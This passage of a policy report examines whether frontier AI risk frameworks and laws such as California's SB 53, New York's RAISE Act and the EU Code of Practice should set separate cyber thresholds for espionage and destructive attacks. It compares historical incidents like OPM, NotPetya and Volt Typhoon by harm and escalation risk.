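States also disagree about whether an intrusion that does no damage violates the target's sovereignty. The British Attorney General argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle that creates no specific rule for cyber activity beyond the existing ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. On this view, a government that enters a foreign ministry's network and only copies files breaks no rule of sovereignty. Sander thinks the position reflects a wish to keep a wide range of activity permitted. Critics he cites warn that it gives other states the same freedom.

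France took a stricter view in 2019, when its defence ministry stated that another state's unauthorised penetration of French systems may breach sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, adopting a common position that a state's unauthorised access to systems on another state's territory is unlawful, with no minimum level of harm required.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* considers whether remotely stealing another country's nuclear launch codes would violate international law. Most of its experts found no violation in the theft itself, because legality depends on the method used, not the value of what the spies take. A few thought the theft would breach sovereignty because its consequences would be so severe.

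These positions have different implications for an AI threshold, although none was written about one. If breaking in is itself wrongful, as the African Union holds, a single threshold for access covers it and the payload hardly matters. If only the effects count, as the British position implies, there is more reason to set a separate threshold for destructive effects. The view held by the minority of the Tallinn experts would require a threshold based on the severity of the consequences, whether the intrusion involves copying or destruction.

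### California and the states that followed it

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for the American state laws on frontier AI. It defines a "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm and a list of things an AI model might do to cause it. According to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or losses.

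The cyber wording covers acts that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", if they amount to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a person committed them. The law does not define "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether the term includes stealing. The separate mention of theft might suggest that it does not, but theft may be listed only to cover crimes such as bank fraud. The uncertainty has little practical effect, since the law covers unsupervised theft either way and requires the same level of harm.

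The condition about human supervision excludes far more. If a foreign intelligence service used a model to break into the US Department of Defense, with officers choosing the targets and checking the model's work, the cyber clause would not cover the operation, however much they stole. It also would not cover the operation if they blacked out a city under the same supervision. The law covers a model that gives a person "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it does not cover any assistance to a human cyberattacker. This gap is much larger than any difference between spying and sabotage.

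If the model works alone, a large theft of state secrets could count, but the harm would be difficult to prove. Suppose it copies the plans of a fighter aircraft and a list of informants. There are two ways the theft might reach the required level:

- Deaths or injuries. If another government kills or seriously injures more than 50 of the informants, the number is high enough. Lawyers would still have to show that the model contributed materially to deaths that other people ordered, and that a single incident caused them.
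- Property. The law includes intangible property, so secret plans may qualify. But the defence ministry still has its copy, and a lawyer would have to argue that the lost secrecy is itself property worth more than $1 billion. State secrets have no market price. A fall in the aircraft maker's share price would not help, because the law excludes lost equity value.

If an unsupervised model interferes with railway signals and 60 passengers die, the deaths count under SB 53 without anyone having to decide what qualifies as property. The law therefore covers destructive attacks more clearly than espionage, though it has no separate category for them.

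The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An American intelligence agency's use of a model to steal foreign secrets therefore does not count as a catastrophic risk, as long as the agency complies with American law. The definition has no equivalent exclusion for foreign agencies.

California's legislature had earlier passed a bill with wording much closer to a threshold for sabotage. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It applied to a model that carried out such attacks or gave precise instructions for them, so it included help to human attackers. The law that replaced it dropped the references to infrastructure and instructions, which made theft easier to include and removed human-directed sabotage from the cyber clause.

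New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition as California's. The 2026 amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, requires harm to more than fifty people or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and it repeats California's words on unsupervised cyberattacks and theft. Some descriptions of the Act still give the figure as 100 people, so an auditor should use the amended text. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' mid-November article *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

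The states differ mainly in enforcement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. California's maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, while New York's rises to $3 million after the first. Illinois has passed a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the others and summarises the cyber part as "an unsupervised cyberattack", which supports the reading that this part does not cover human-directed attacks.

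None of these laws sets the thresholds that companies must use. California requires large developers to define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows those thresholds to have several tiers. A company could comply with either a single cyber threshold or separate ones for espionage and destructive attack.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, but Meta declined. The Code lists four systemic risks, including "cyber offence", that every signatory must assess for its most capable models.

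That entry covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It includes models that make such attacks possible for less skilled people and models that increase the impact attackers can achieve. Its examples are automated discovery of vulnerabilities, exploit writing, operational use and the scaling of attacks. Critical infrastructure is only an example of a target, so the entry also covers attacks on other targets. Most of the examples concern gaining access to systems, which both espionage and destructive attacks require.

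A large theft of state secrets would fit this entry more easily than California's definition, because the entry requires no minimum death toll or financial loss and covers help to human attackers. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on public security. A campaign against a dozen governments would very probably count. A quiet theft from one ministry is more doubtful because the entry refers to large-scale attacks. An assessor would have to decide whether "large-scale" refers to the number of targets or the amount of harm.

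The Code does distinguish between kinds of harm in its rules for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to make an initial report if their model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model itself. Destructive effects can therefore require an earlier initial report than theft, but the Code does not make this distinction in the part that deals with capabilities.

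Signatories to the Code write their own capability tiers. The Code would allow a company to define one tier for stealing information and another for damaging infrastructure, both under the single heading of cyber offence.

### The British and American governments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most relevant British text, let companies define danger for themselves. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The commitments are voluntary and contain no cyber definition, number of deaths or financial figure, so whether a theft of state secrets counts depends on each company's own threshold. In 2024, British ministers promised legislation on the most powerful models, but they had introduced no such bill by the end of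 2025.

The United States has an official but secret cyber threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing.

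The order's published text does not distinguish spying from damage at this stage. The NSA's classified tests may do so, since the agency has more experience with the difference than most, but outsiders cannot check. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification may also let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. The published wording requires no particular harm, which suggests that a model that could steal state secrets would probably qualify because of its ability to break into systems.

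The order does refer to both hazards in its provisions on crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer", and cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal use. Like the European Code, the order separates the two hazards when it addresses what people have done with a model rather than what the model can do.

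The federal text containing the June threshold is no longer the latest, because the administration announced another executive order and an agreement with AI companies on September 29, 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. Anyone auditing against the June threshold should check whether the September documents changed it.

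### Anthropic's proposal for legislation

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for obligations that governments would impose on the largest developers. The proposal has no legal force. Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Offensive cyber operations are a single category, and its name doesn't indicate whether theft and damage count equally.

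Developers would publish a report on all four risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. The report would have to list the threat models the company is tracking and explain how its models' capabilities relate to each and what safeguards address each. A company could list espionage and destructive attack as separate threat models without any change to the single legal category, and an auditor could see whether it had tested for both. Anthropic's options include an agency that could fine a developer or block its further releases if a review found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

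Whether stolen state secrets would count depends on how legislators adapted the definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's summary refers only to significant death, injury or damage, and a footnote recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53. If legislators copied that law's wording in full, a cyberattack would count only if it had no meaningful human supervision. This would exclude most operations by human spies and saboteurs, even though the proposal lists offensive cyber operations among its main concerns. Copying only the figures for deaths and property would avoid this problem, but stolen secrets would still be hard to price.

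### How much of the older division carries over

Most of the older rules classify operations by what the intruder did or why. A developer testing a model before release has no operation to examine, so no one can apply the 2012 directive's "primary purpose" test to a model's abilities.

Laws on tools are a better comparison, and they mostly do not separate espionage from destructive attack. The main exception is the European category of cyber-surveillance items, which depends on a special design that general-purpose models lack. Advocates of two capability thresholds can cite the older law as evidence that societies regard stealing and destroying as different wrongs, but it is poor evidence that anyone can tell the two abilities apart in advance.

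The law's tolerance of espionage may also be a poor guide for AI risk frameworks. Governments leave spying unregulated partly because they want to keep doing it, and a company deciding whether to release a model to the public does not share that interest. Even if the company's own government may lawfully steal foreign secrets, that does not justify giving every other government the same ability. The opposing argument is that states tolerate spying because it does less harm or is less likely to start a war. Those reasons would be relevant to a company, but the legal rules alone cannot show that they are true.

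The older definitions are more useful for outcome thresholds, which already name a harmful event. A drafter could adapt the American statute and define destructive effects as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, including the physical processes they control. Intelligence collection would then mean a loss of confidentiality without such impairment, apart from minor changes needed to get in and stay hidden. The framework could also apply one severity test to both, as the 2012 directive does, so that stealing launch codes would not be treated more lightly merely because the intruder disrupted no systems.

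In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own published framework, and it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to that framework. A developer that promises separate assessments of espionage and destructive attack therefore has to carry out both, even though the law doesn't require it to separate them.

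## How the harms of stolen information and damaged systems compare

Criminal codes and international law treat stealing information and damaging systems as different wrongs. Anyone writing a risk framework also needs to know whether the two cause different losses, and the best evidence comes from past operations. Seven operations, four thefts of information and three acts of damage, have enough public detail to compare. None of them used an advanced AI model. The sample is also skewed, because a blackout is hard to miss while the most successful spying remains undiscovered.

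### Four thefts of information

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's files on its own staff, disclosed two breaches affecting more than 22.1 million people, which investigators overwhelmingly linked to China, according to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026). The files included the family, health and financial histories of people who had applied for security clearances. The thieves also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*. OPM had spotted and removed one intruder in May 2014 without noticing a second. The second took the background checks by early August 2014 and the fingerprints in March 2015, according to Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely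 connected congressional probe concludes*.

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds. The intruders gained full access to files and email at at least nine government agencies and about 100 companies, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) calls the operation espionage, but adds that it gave Russia the ability to spy on "or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems.

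Salt Typhoon is the industry's name for a Chinese group that broke into telephone companies. (Volt Typhoon, a different Chinese group, prepares for attacks on infrastructure.) In November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign spy who learns that the FBI is tapping his phone can stop using it. By August 2025 the FBI had identified victims in 80 countries.

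Night Dragon was a campaign against at least five, and perhaps twelve, oil and energy companies between 2007 and 2011. The intruders took financial documents about exploration and bidding, and in some cases data from industrial control systems. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) estimates that the losses may have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The intruders did not sabotage anything, but the laboratory warns that the control-system data could help with a later, more targeted attack.

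### Three acts of damage

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017 through an update to a tax and accounting program. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no working way to get their files back. It spread around the world within hours. Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

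In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three regional power companies in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers in the second attack had also tried to disable protective equipment, which could have caused lasting physical damage, but failed because they made mistakes.

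Triton was malicious software found in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant. It targeted the safety system, the separate set of computers that shuts equipment down before it explodes or leaks toxic gas. The intruders' errors apparently triggered a shutdown, and nobody was hurt.

### Speed, visibility and repair

A destructive attack usually does its harm quickly, even after slow preparation. The hackers had been inside the Ukrainian power companies for months before they cut the power. Stolen information may not cause harm until years after the theft, or may never cause any.

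Damage is also easier to notice than theft, although victims can mistake its cause. When the Saudi plant shut down in June 2017, engineers blamed a mechanical fault, so the malicious software stayed in place until a second shutdown in August. The oil companies in Night Dragon went much longer without knowing about the intrusions, which probably began in 2007. The security industry started monitoring them only in late 2009. OPM kept such poor records of its network activity that the country will never know for certain which documents it lost, according to the congressional report described in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). A theft does more harm when the owner doesn't know about it, because the owner keeps relying on a secret that someone else knows.

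In these cases, damage was mostly easier to recover from than theft, although people often assume the opposite. Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, although their control centres were still not working properly two months later. Maersk rebuilt a network of 45,000 computers in about ten days, though it was lucky that a power cut had disconnected a machine in Ghana holding the only surviving copy of some essential network records. The 5.6 million people whose fingerprints were stolen from OPM cannot get new ones. OPM's ten years of identity protection are now running out, but the thieves can keep the files indefinitely.

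The exceptions are serious. No one can reverse a death, and a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace.

The two hazards also harm different people. Damage mainly hurts the owners of the systems and anyone who depends on them, and it can spread beyond the target, as NotPetya did when it reached a Danish shipping company and an American drugmaker. Theft often hurts people who had no control over the system's security, such as the relatives named in OPM's background checks. It may also hurt a government more than it hurts the company that held the data, since a telephone company can still connect every call after its records of FBI wiretaps are stolen.

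### Why the losses are hard to price

Insurance offers the most direct comparison. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers' Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021) compares that estimated $90 million with more than $3 billion for NotPetya, over thirty times as much. One of the analysts behind the SolarWinds estimate, quoted in CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Could Cost Cyber Insurance Firms $90 Million*, called the hack "devastating" for national security but not a catastrophe for insurers. Many of its victims were federal agencies, which typically don't buy cyber insurance.

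Insurance figures can understate damage as well. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, reportedly had no cyber insurance when an attack stopped its production in September 2025. It made no cars that month, a loss that could be counted even without insurance claims. S&P Global (2025) reports a quarterly loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, against a profit of £398 million a year earlier. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents, put the cost to the whole economy at £1.9 billion.

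Estimates for SolarWinds vary far more. An expert quoted by TribLive guessed that the cost could be "hundreds of billions of dollars", multiplying the cost of responding to a breach by 18,000 victims. SolarWinds later explained that 18,000 was the number of customers who might have been vulnerable, and that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the guess implies about $11 million per victim, or $1.1 billion for 100 victims. The lower total is probably too low, since many of the other customers still had to investigate. The choice of victim count changes the estimate by a factor of 180, and neither total includes the value of the information Russia obtained.

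Neither the government's contracts after the OPM breach nor the payments to victims measure the harm. The government signed identity protection contracts worth up to $756 million, for a level of cover that its own auditors called "likely unnecessary". The victims' lawsuit produced a $63 million fund, from which just over 5,000 people received $4.8 million. Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025) explains that the law allowed payment only to people who could prove a financial loss, such as the cost of credit monitoring.

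The main loss from the theft of Office of Personnel Management (OPM) files was probably the damage to American intelligence work, which no court could compensate. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The files included background checks on State Department staff, so China could compare them with a list of people working at the embassy. Anyone on the embassy's list but missing from the files might be a spy.

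### The seven cases against two severity figures

The severe-harm thresholds in OpenAI's framework and California's SB 53 give very different results for these seven cases. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. SB 53's other conditions, such as the lack of human oversight, would exclude all seven, so the comparison below covers only the size of the harm.

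NotPetya has no confirmed deaths, so only its $10 billion in losses counts. That is a twentieth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, so NotPetya falls far below OpenAI's level. The total is ten times SB 53's figure, but that law counts only property losses, and part of the $10 billion was lost business. NotPetya still very probably exceeds SB 53's figure, because wiped computers and destroyed data are property, and Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

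| Incident | Known harm | OpenAI's level | SB 53's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | Records of 22.1 million people; up to $756 million for identity protection | No | No |
| SolarWinds | Access to nine agencies and about 100 companies; no agreed cost | Only on the highest guess | Doubtful |
| Salt Typhoon | Call records, private communications, wiretap information; no agreed cost | Not shown | Not shown |
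| Night Dragon | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, over several years and companies | No | No |
| NotPetya | More than $10 billion | No | Very probably |
| Ukraine's power grid | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours; later, part of Kyiv for an hour | No | No |
| Triton | Plant shutdowns, no injuries | No | No |

None of the seven operations clearly reaches OpenAI's threshold, and only NotPetya clearly reaches California's. Two of the three destructive operations reach neither, and the OPM breach probably came closer to a billion dollars in losses than the Ukrainian blackouts did. The gap between theft and damage is therefore smaller than it first appears. SB 53's focus on property may also exclude some disruption. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost well over a billion dollars, but much of that was lost production at the company and its suppliers, which a lawyer could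 argue is not a loss of property.

Thresholds are about future risk, so an assessor also has to consider what each kind of operation could do, and there the difference is clearer. If Triton's operators had disabled the safety system and then caused a leak, they might have killed far more than 50 people. The accidental gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands. An assessor can trace such deaths to control of a plant in a few steps, but tracing comparable harm to the OPM breach would require knowing what China decided to do with the files and which Americans or informants suffered for it.

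If a framework's severity figures leave out espionage losses because no one dies and nobody agrees on a price, a company could correctly report that even a repeat of Salt Typhoon would not count as severe. It would then have little reason to test for espionage or reserve safeguards for it. Splitting the cyber threshold but keeping the same severity figures would expose this problem, which a single threshold hides.

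A measure of severity that includes disruption to government would help. The Frontier Model Forum quotes the US emergency agency's definition of a catastrophe, which includes disruption severely affecting "government functions" as well as deaths and economic damage. Under that definition, an assessor could count the agencies that lost control of their communications, or the officers who had to leave their posts, without putting a price on stolen secrets. The British risk register, which the Forum also cites, would not help much because its thresholds are more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses.

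### How stolen information can lead to deaths

Some spying helps people aim weapons. Amazon's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* (2025) describes two Iranian cases. In one, a group that Amazon links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into ship-tracking systems and, separately, a vessel's onboard cameras. In January 2024 it searched for the location of a particular ship. Days later, Iran-backed Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at that ship and missed. In the other, a different Iranian group gained access to live camera feeds from Jerusalem on June 17, 2025. Iran fired missiles at the city on June 23, and Israeli officials said Iran was using hacked cameras to correct its aim.

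This is good evidence that governments use hacked information for targeting, but weaker evidence of how many people die as a result. Amazon can show that the hackers had access to cameras and when, but not that a camera changed where a missile landed. Iran would presumably have fired at Jerusalem anyway, so the hacking added only the harm that came from better aim, which no one has measured.

Cases like these are hard to classify as either espionage or destructive attack. The hackers copied information and left the cameras running, which makes the operation intelligence collection, but its purpose was to help destroy something. A threshold that covered only destructive effects on the computers would miss it.

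Stolen weapons designs lead to harm more slowly. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft, including the C-17 transport plane. A rival that steals a design may save years of work and learn the original's weaknesses, but it still needs engineers and factories to build the weapon. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons have become so complex that stolen plans are not enough to reproduce them. An AI model might supply some of the missing expertise, which would make the stolen files more dangerous.

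Spying can also endanger people directly. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed them or China had hacked the agency's covert communications. If hacking was responsible, this was one of the deadliest known cyber operations. It would still fall below SB 53's figure of 50 if the true number of deaths is close to the Times's minimum.

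### Ransomware and stolen money

Much of the cybercrime that people suffer falls outside the usual meanings of spying and sabotage. Ransomware gangs often steal files before locking them, so that they can threaten to publish the files if the victim restores its systems without paying. In February 2024 one gang attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American medical system. The gang stole information on about 190 million people, and pharmacies across the country struggled to process prescriptions. The owner, UnitedHealth, estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year.

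When a ransomware gang steals and locks a victim's files, the theft counts as collection under the definitions used here. Locking the files counts as a destructive effect because it disrupts systems, even if the gang later hands over the key. An AI company with two thresholds would have to count the attack under both or choose one. The disruption can be fatal. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result during a ransomware attack on its laboratory provider had contributed to a patient's death.

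Data extortion involves stealing files without locking them. In 2023 a gang called Cl0p copied files from more than 2,000 organisations through a flaw in a file-transfer program. It didn't lock anything, but demanded money to keep the files private. Technically this looks like espionage, but the thieves want the victim to know about the theft, and the information is valuable to them mainly because the victim will pay.

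Theft of money is neither espionage nor a destructive attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported that November in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The thieves presumably had to collect information to reach the money, but the money was their goal, and an exchange can lose billions while its computers run normally.

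Unlike the harm from espionage, the loss from the Binance theft also has a clear dollar value, because the exchange no longer has the money. The loss is more than six times SB 53's figure but far below OpenAI's. The theft may also have further consequences. A UN panel reported in 2024 that it was investigating suspected North Korean cryptocurrency thefts worth about $3 billion over seven years, about half the value of the Binance theft, and that the proceeds reportedly helped to fund weapons of mass destruction.

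A framework that replaced "cyberattack" with espionage and destructive attack could therefore omit a third harm, financial theft, which has caused larger and better-documented losses than most of the cases in the table. Even Meta's entry for fraud and scams may not cover a break-in at an exchange.

### Which harm deserves priority

The argument for giving destructive attacks priority is that they can kill people more directly and leave less time to respond. Operators may have only minutes to act after someone disables a plant's safety system, while an owner who discovers that the plant's designs were stolen may have months to change them. Destructive attacks also require less from the attacker afterwards, since a criminal who can cause a blackout needs no army or factory to turn it into harm. They can also spread beyond the attacker's control, as NotPetya did.

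This argument's weakness is that it depends on disasters that have not happened. Hackers have caused very few confirmed deaths by damaging systems, and the blackouts in Ukraine were shorter than many caused by storms. That record may be partly luck, as the errors in Triton suggest. The few governments with the necessary skill may also have shown restraint, and an AI model that spread the skill more widely would weaken that protection.

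Espionage looks more harmful when losses are added up. The IP Commission, a private American group led by former officials, estimated in 2017 that the theft of trade secrets cost the United States between $180 billion and $540 billion a year. The upper part of that range would reach OpenAI's figure. But the estimate is shaky because it takes one to three percent of national income, a range that earlier researchers had based partly on other illegal activities, and because it includes secrets stolen by employees as well as hackers. A company could not use it to estimate how much harm a more capable model would add.

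Still, SB 53 requires that the harm come from a single incident, so it would exclude a loss from a thousand separate thefts even if that loss were measured perfectly. This omission may matter more with AI models, which can reduce the cost of each theft and so increase the number of thefts. For a single operation, destructive attacks deserve stricter treatment than espionage because their worst case is deadlier and leaves less time to respond. For espionage, a framework would do better to estimate the total losses from all the operations a model could support in a year.

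## How spying and destructive attacks lead to escalation

The losses compared so far are those the operations cause directly. Governments also react to the intrusions they discover, and a reaction that led to war could kill far more people than any framework's severity figure specifies. Scholars of international relations use "escalation" to mean a significant increase in a conflict's intensity or scope. If destructive attacks caused escalation and spying did not, that would be a strong argument for separate thresholds.

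### How an intrusion could lead to war

Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, describe one route from hacking to armed conflict and ask whether the United States and China might follow it. They argue that while a country can design and build a missile at home, its hackers have to do much of the work for a serious cyberattack inside the victim's network, and the result usually works only there. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, followed months or years of spying on Iranian targets and would have been useless against centrifuges in North Korea. A review of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine concluded that the hackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance rather than their tools or expertise. Attacks that need no such preparation, such as flooding a bank's website with traffic, tend to do little damage. A government that wants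 to be able to stop another country's trains in a war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

If the railway's defenders find the intruders, they will struggle to work out why the intruders are there. A burst of messages between the intruders and their hidden software might mean that an attack is close, but ordinary spying can produce one too. The intruding government cannot easily reassure the victim. It would have to admit to the intrusion in order to promise that it is only reading freight lists, and the victim could use that admission to find and remove the hackers. The promise would also offer little reassurance, because the government could use the same access to attack the next day. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the operation behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as espionage.

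This uncertainty is most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose that two countries' military aircraft collide and both governments think they may soon be at war. Their defenders search harder, so they are more likely to find intruders who have been present for years. The leaders would like to establish who broke in and why, and then clear the network, but they may not have time. Buchanan and Cunningham give four reasons why they might assume the worst:

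- They fear losing a military advantage if they wait and the attack comes.
- The crisis has already convinced them that the other side is hostile.
- The discovery surprises and angers them, and angry people take more risks.
- The specialists who know that such intrusions are routine are not in the room.

The leaders might then strike first, with a cyberattack or conventional weapons, to prevent an attack that nobody had ordered. Scholars call this inadvertent escalation because the intruding government did not expect its spying to provoke anyone.

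If the intruder expects the victim's defenders to remove its hackers soon, it may also be tempted to act before it loses access. Buchanan and Cunningham, whose own argument rests on the victim, report that some Chinese scholars worry more about this temptation than about the victim's fear.

When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, no military crisis between the United States and China had tested the theory, so they looked for evidence of how each side thinks. In 1998, at a time of tension with Iraq, American officials discovered intruders in military logistics and communications networks. A general on the Joint Staff worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Investigators eventually traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. According to a 2013 Chinese military text, an operator can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key, but surveillance is unlikely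 to start a crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham found no attempt to reconcile the two statements. They also found that Washington had a dedicated line to Moscow for cyber emergencies but none to Beijing, except one for police matters.

They conclude that the evidence does not clearly support the theory, but doesn't show that the risk is a myth either. Leaders who discover an intrusion might decide that it poses little threat, or that it is serious but not worth a war.

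### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that American officials accuse of preparing attacks on infrastructure, is the best-documented case of the problem. The group became publicly known in May 2023, when Microsoft concluded with only medium confidence that Volt Typhoon was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

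American agencies were more confident by February 2024, when they and several allies issued a joint advisory, CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. They had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of which the group had been able to access for at least five years. The agencies concluded with "high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to disrupt operational technology. The NSA (2024) added that the attacks would come in a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

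CISA and its partner agencies considered the hackers' choice of targets and behaviour inconsistent with traditional espionage. The group repeatedly stole passwords and studied how the networks worked, but otherwise took little. In one confirmed case it reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies had no destructive software as evidence, because the hackers left little malicious software of any kind.

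Their reasoning is persuasive, but they reached their judgement more than eight months after Microsoft's, in peacetime and with evidence from many organisations. A government in a crisis might have a few days to make such a judgement. The case is still difficult to classify. Bamber and Shelley, writing for a European database of cyber incidents, call it a long-running espionage campaign and also report the assessment that it was preparation for disruption. The database lists the incident type as data theft and hijacking.

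China rejects the accusation. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping* (2024), called Volt Typhoon an international ransomware group and accused American agencies and companies of framing China to win budgets and contracts. The ministry relied on reports from Chinese cybersecurity bodies. Trellix, a Western security company, accused China's national agency of misrepresenting Western research to support the ransomware claim, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*.

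An American news report later claimed that Chinese officials had indicated at a December 2024 meeting that China was behind the intrusions and that they resulted from American military support for Taiwan. China's foreign ministry called this "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), and urged Washington to act responsibly "so as to avoid miscalculation". If the news report was right, the intrusions were partly a warning, so the United States would have had to know about them for the warning to work.

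China accuses the United States of the same thing. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports a ministry spokesman's response in August 2026 to American claims about a different group. He said that the NSA had placed disruptive capabilities in China's National Time Service Center. Whether or not either country's claim is true, officials on both sides say publicly that the other's hackers are preparing to attack.

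The intrusions have continued. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has reached its targets since late 2023 through a constantly changing set of hijacked devices, and that researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen have notified hundreds of victims. The victims include water, energy, rail and emergency services, but also universities and defence contractors, which are ordinary targets for spies. Sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say the group also affected Energy Department facilities. The group's choice of targets is therefore weaker evidence of its purpose than it was in 2024, and some of these intrusions may be simple espionage.

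The publicly known American response has been restrained. Officials issued warnings, and the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group was using. This supports people who doubt that intrusions lead to war, although the discovery did not come during a military crisis.

### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear-armed states depend on early-warning satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles, and on command systems to carry orders to their forces. A country that lost either might be unable to retaliate against a nuclear strike. Leaders who found an intruder in these systems might therefore think a strike was coming, and feel pressure to use their weapons while they still could.

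A state may break into a rival's nuclear systems to check that the rival is not preparing to launch, but the victim cannot see that motive. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argued in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that a state could mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear deterrent, and that fear of such an attack could be dangerous whether or not the attack would work. Spies might also enter a nuclear system unintentionally, because some satellites and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

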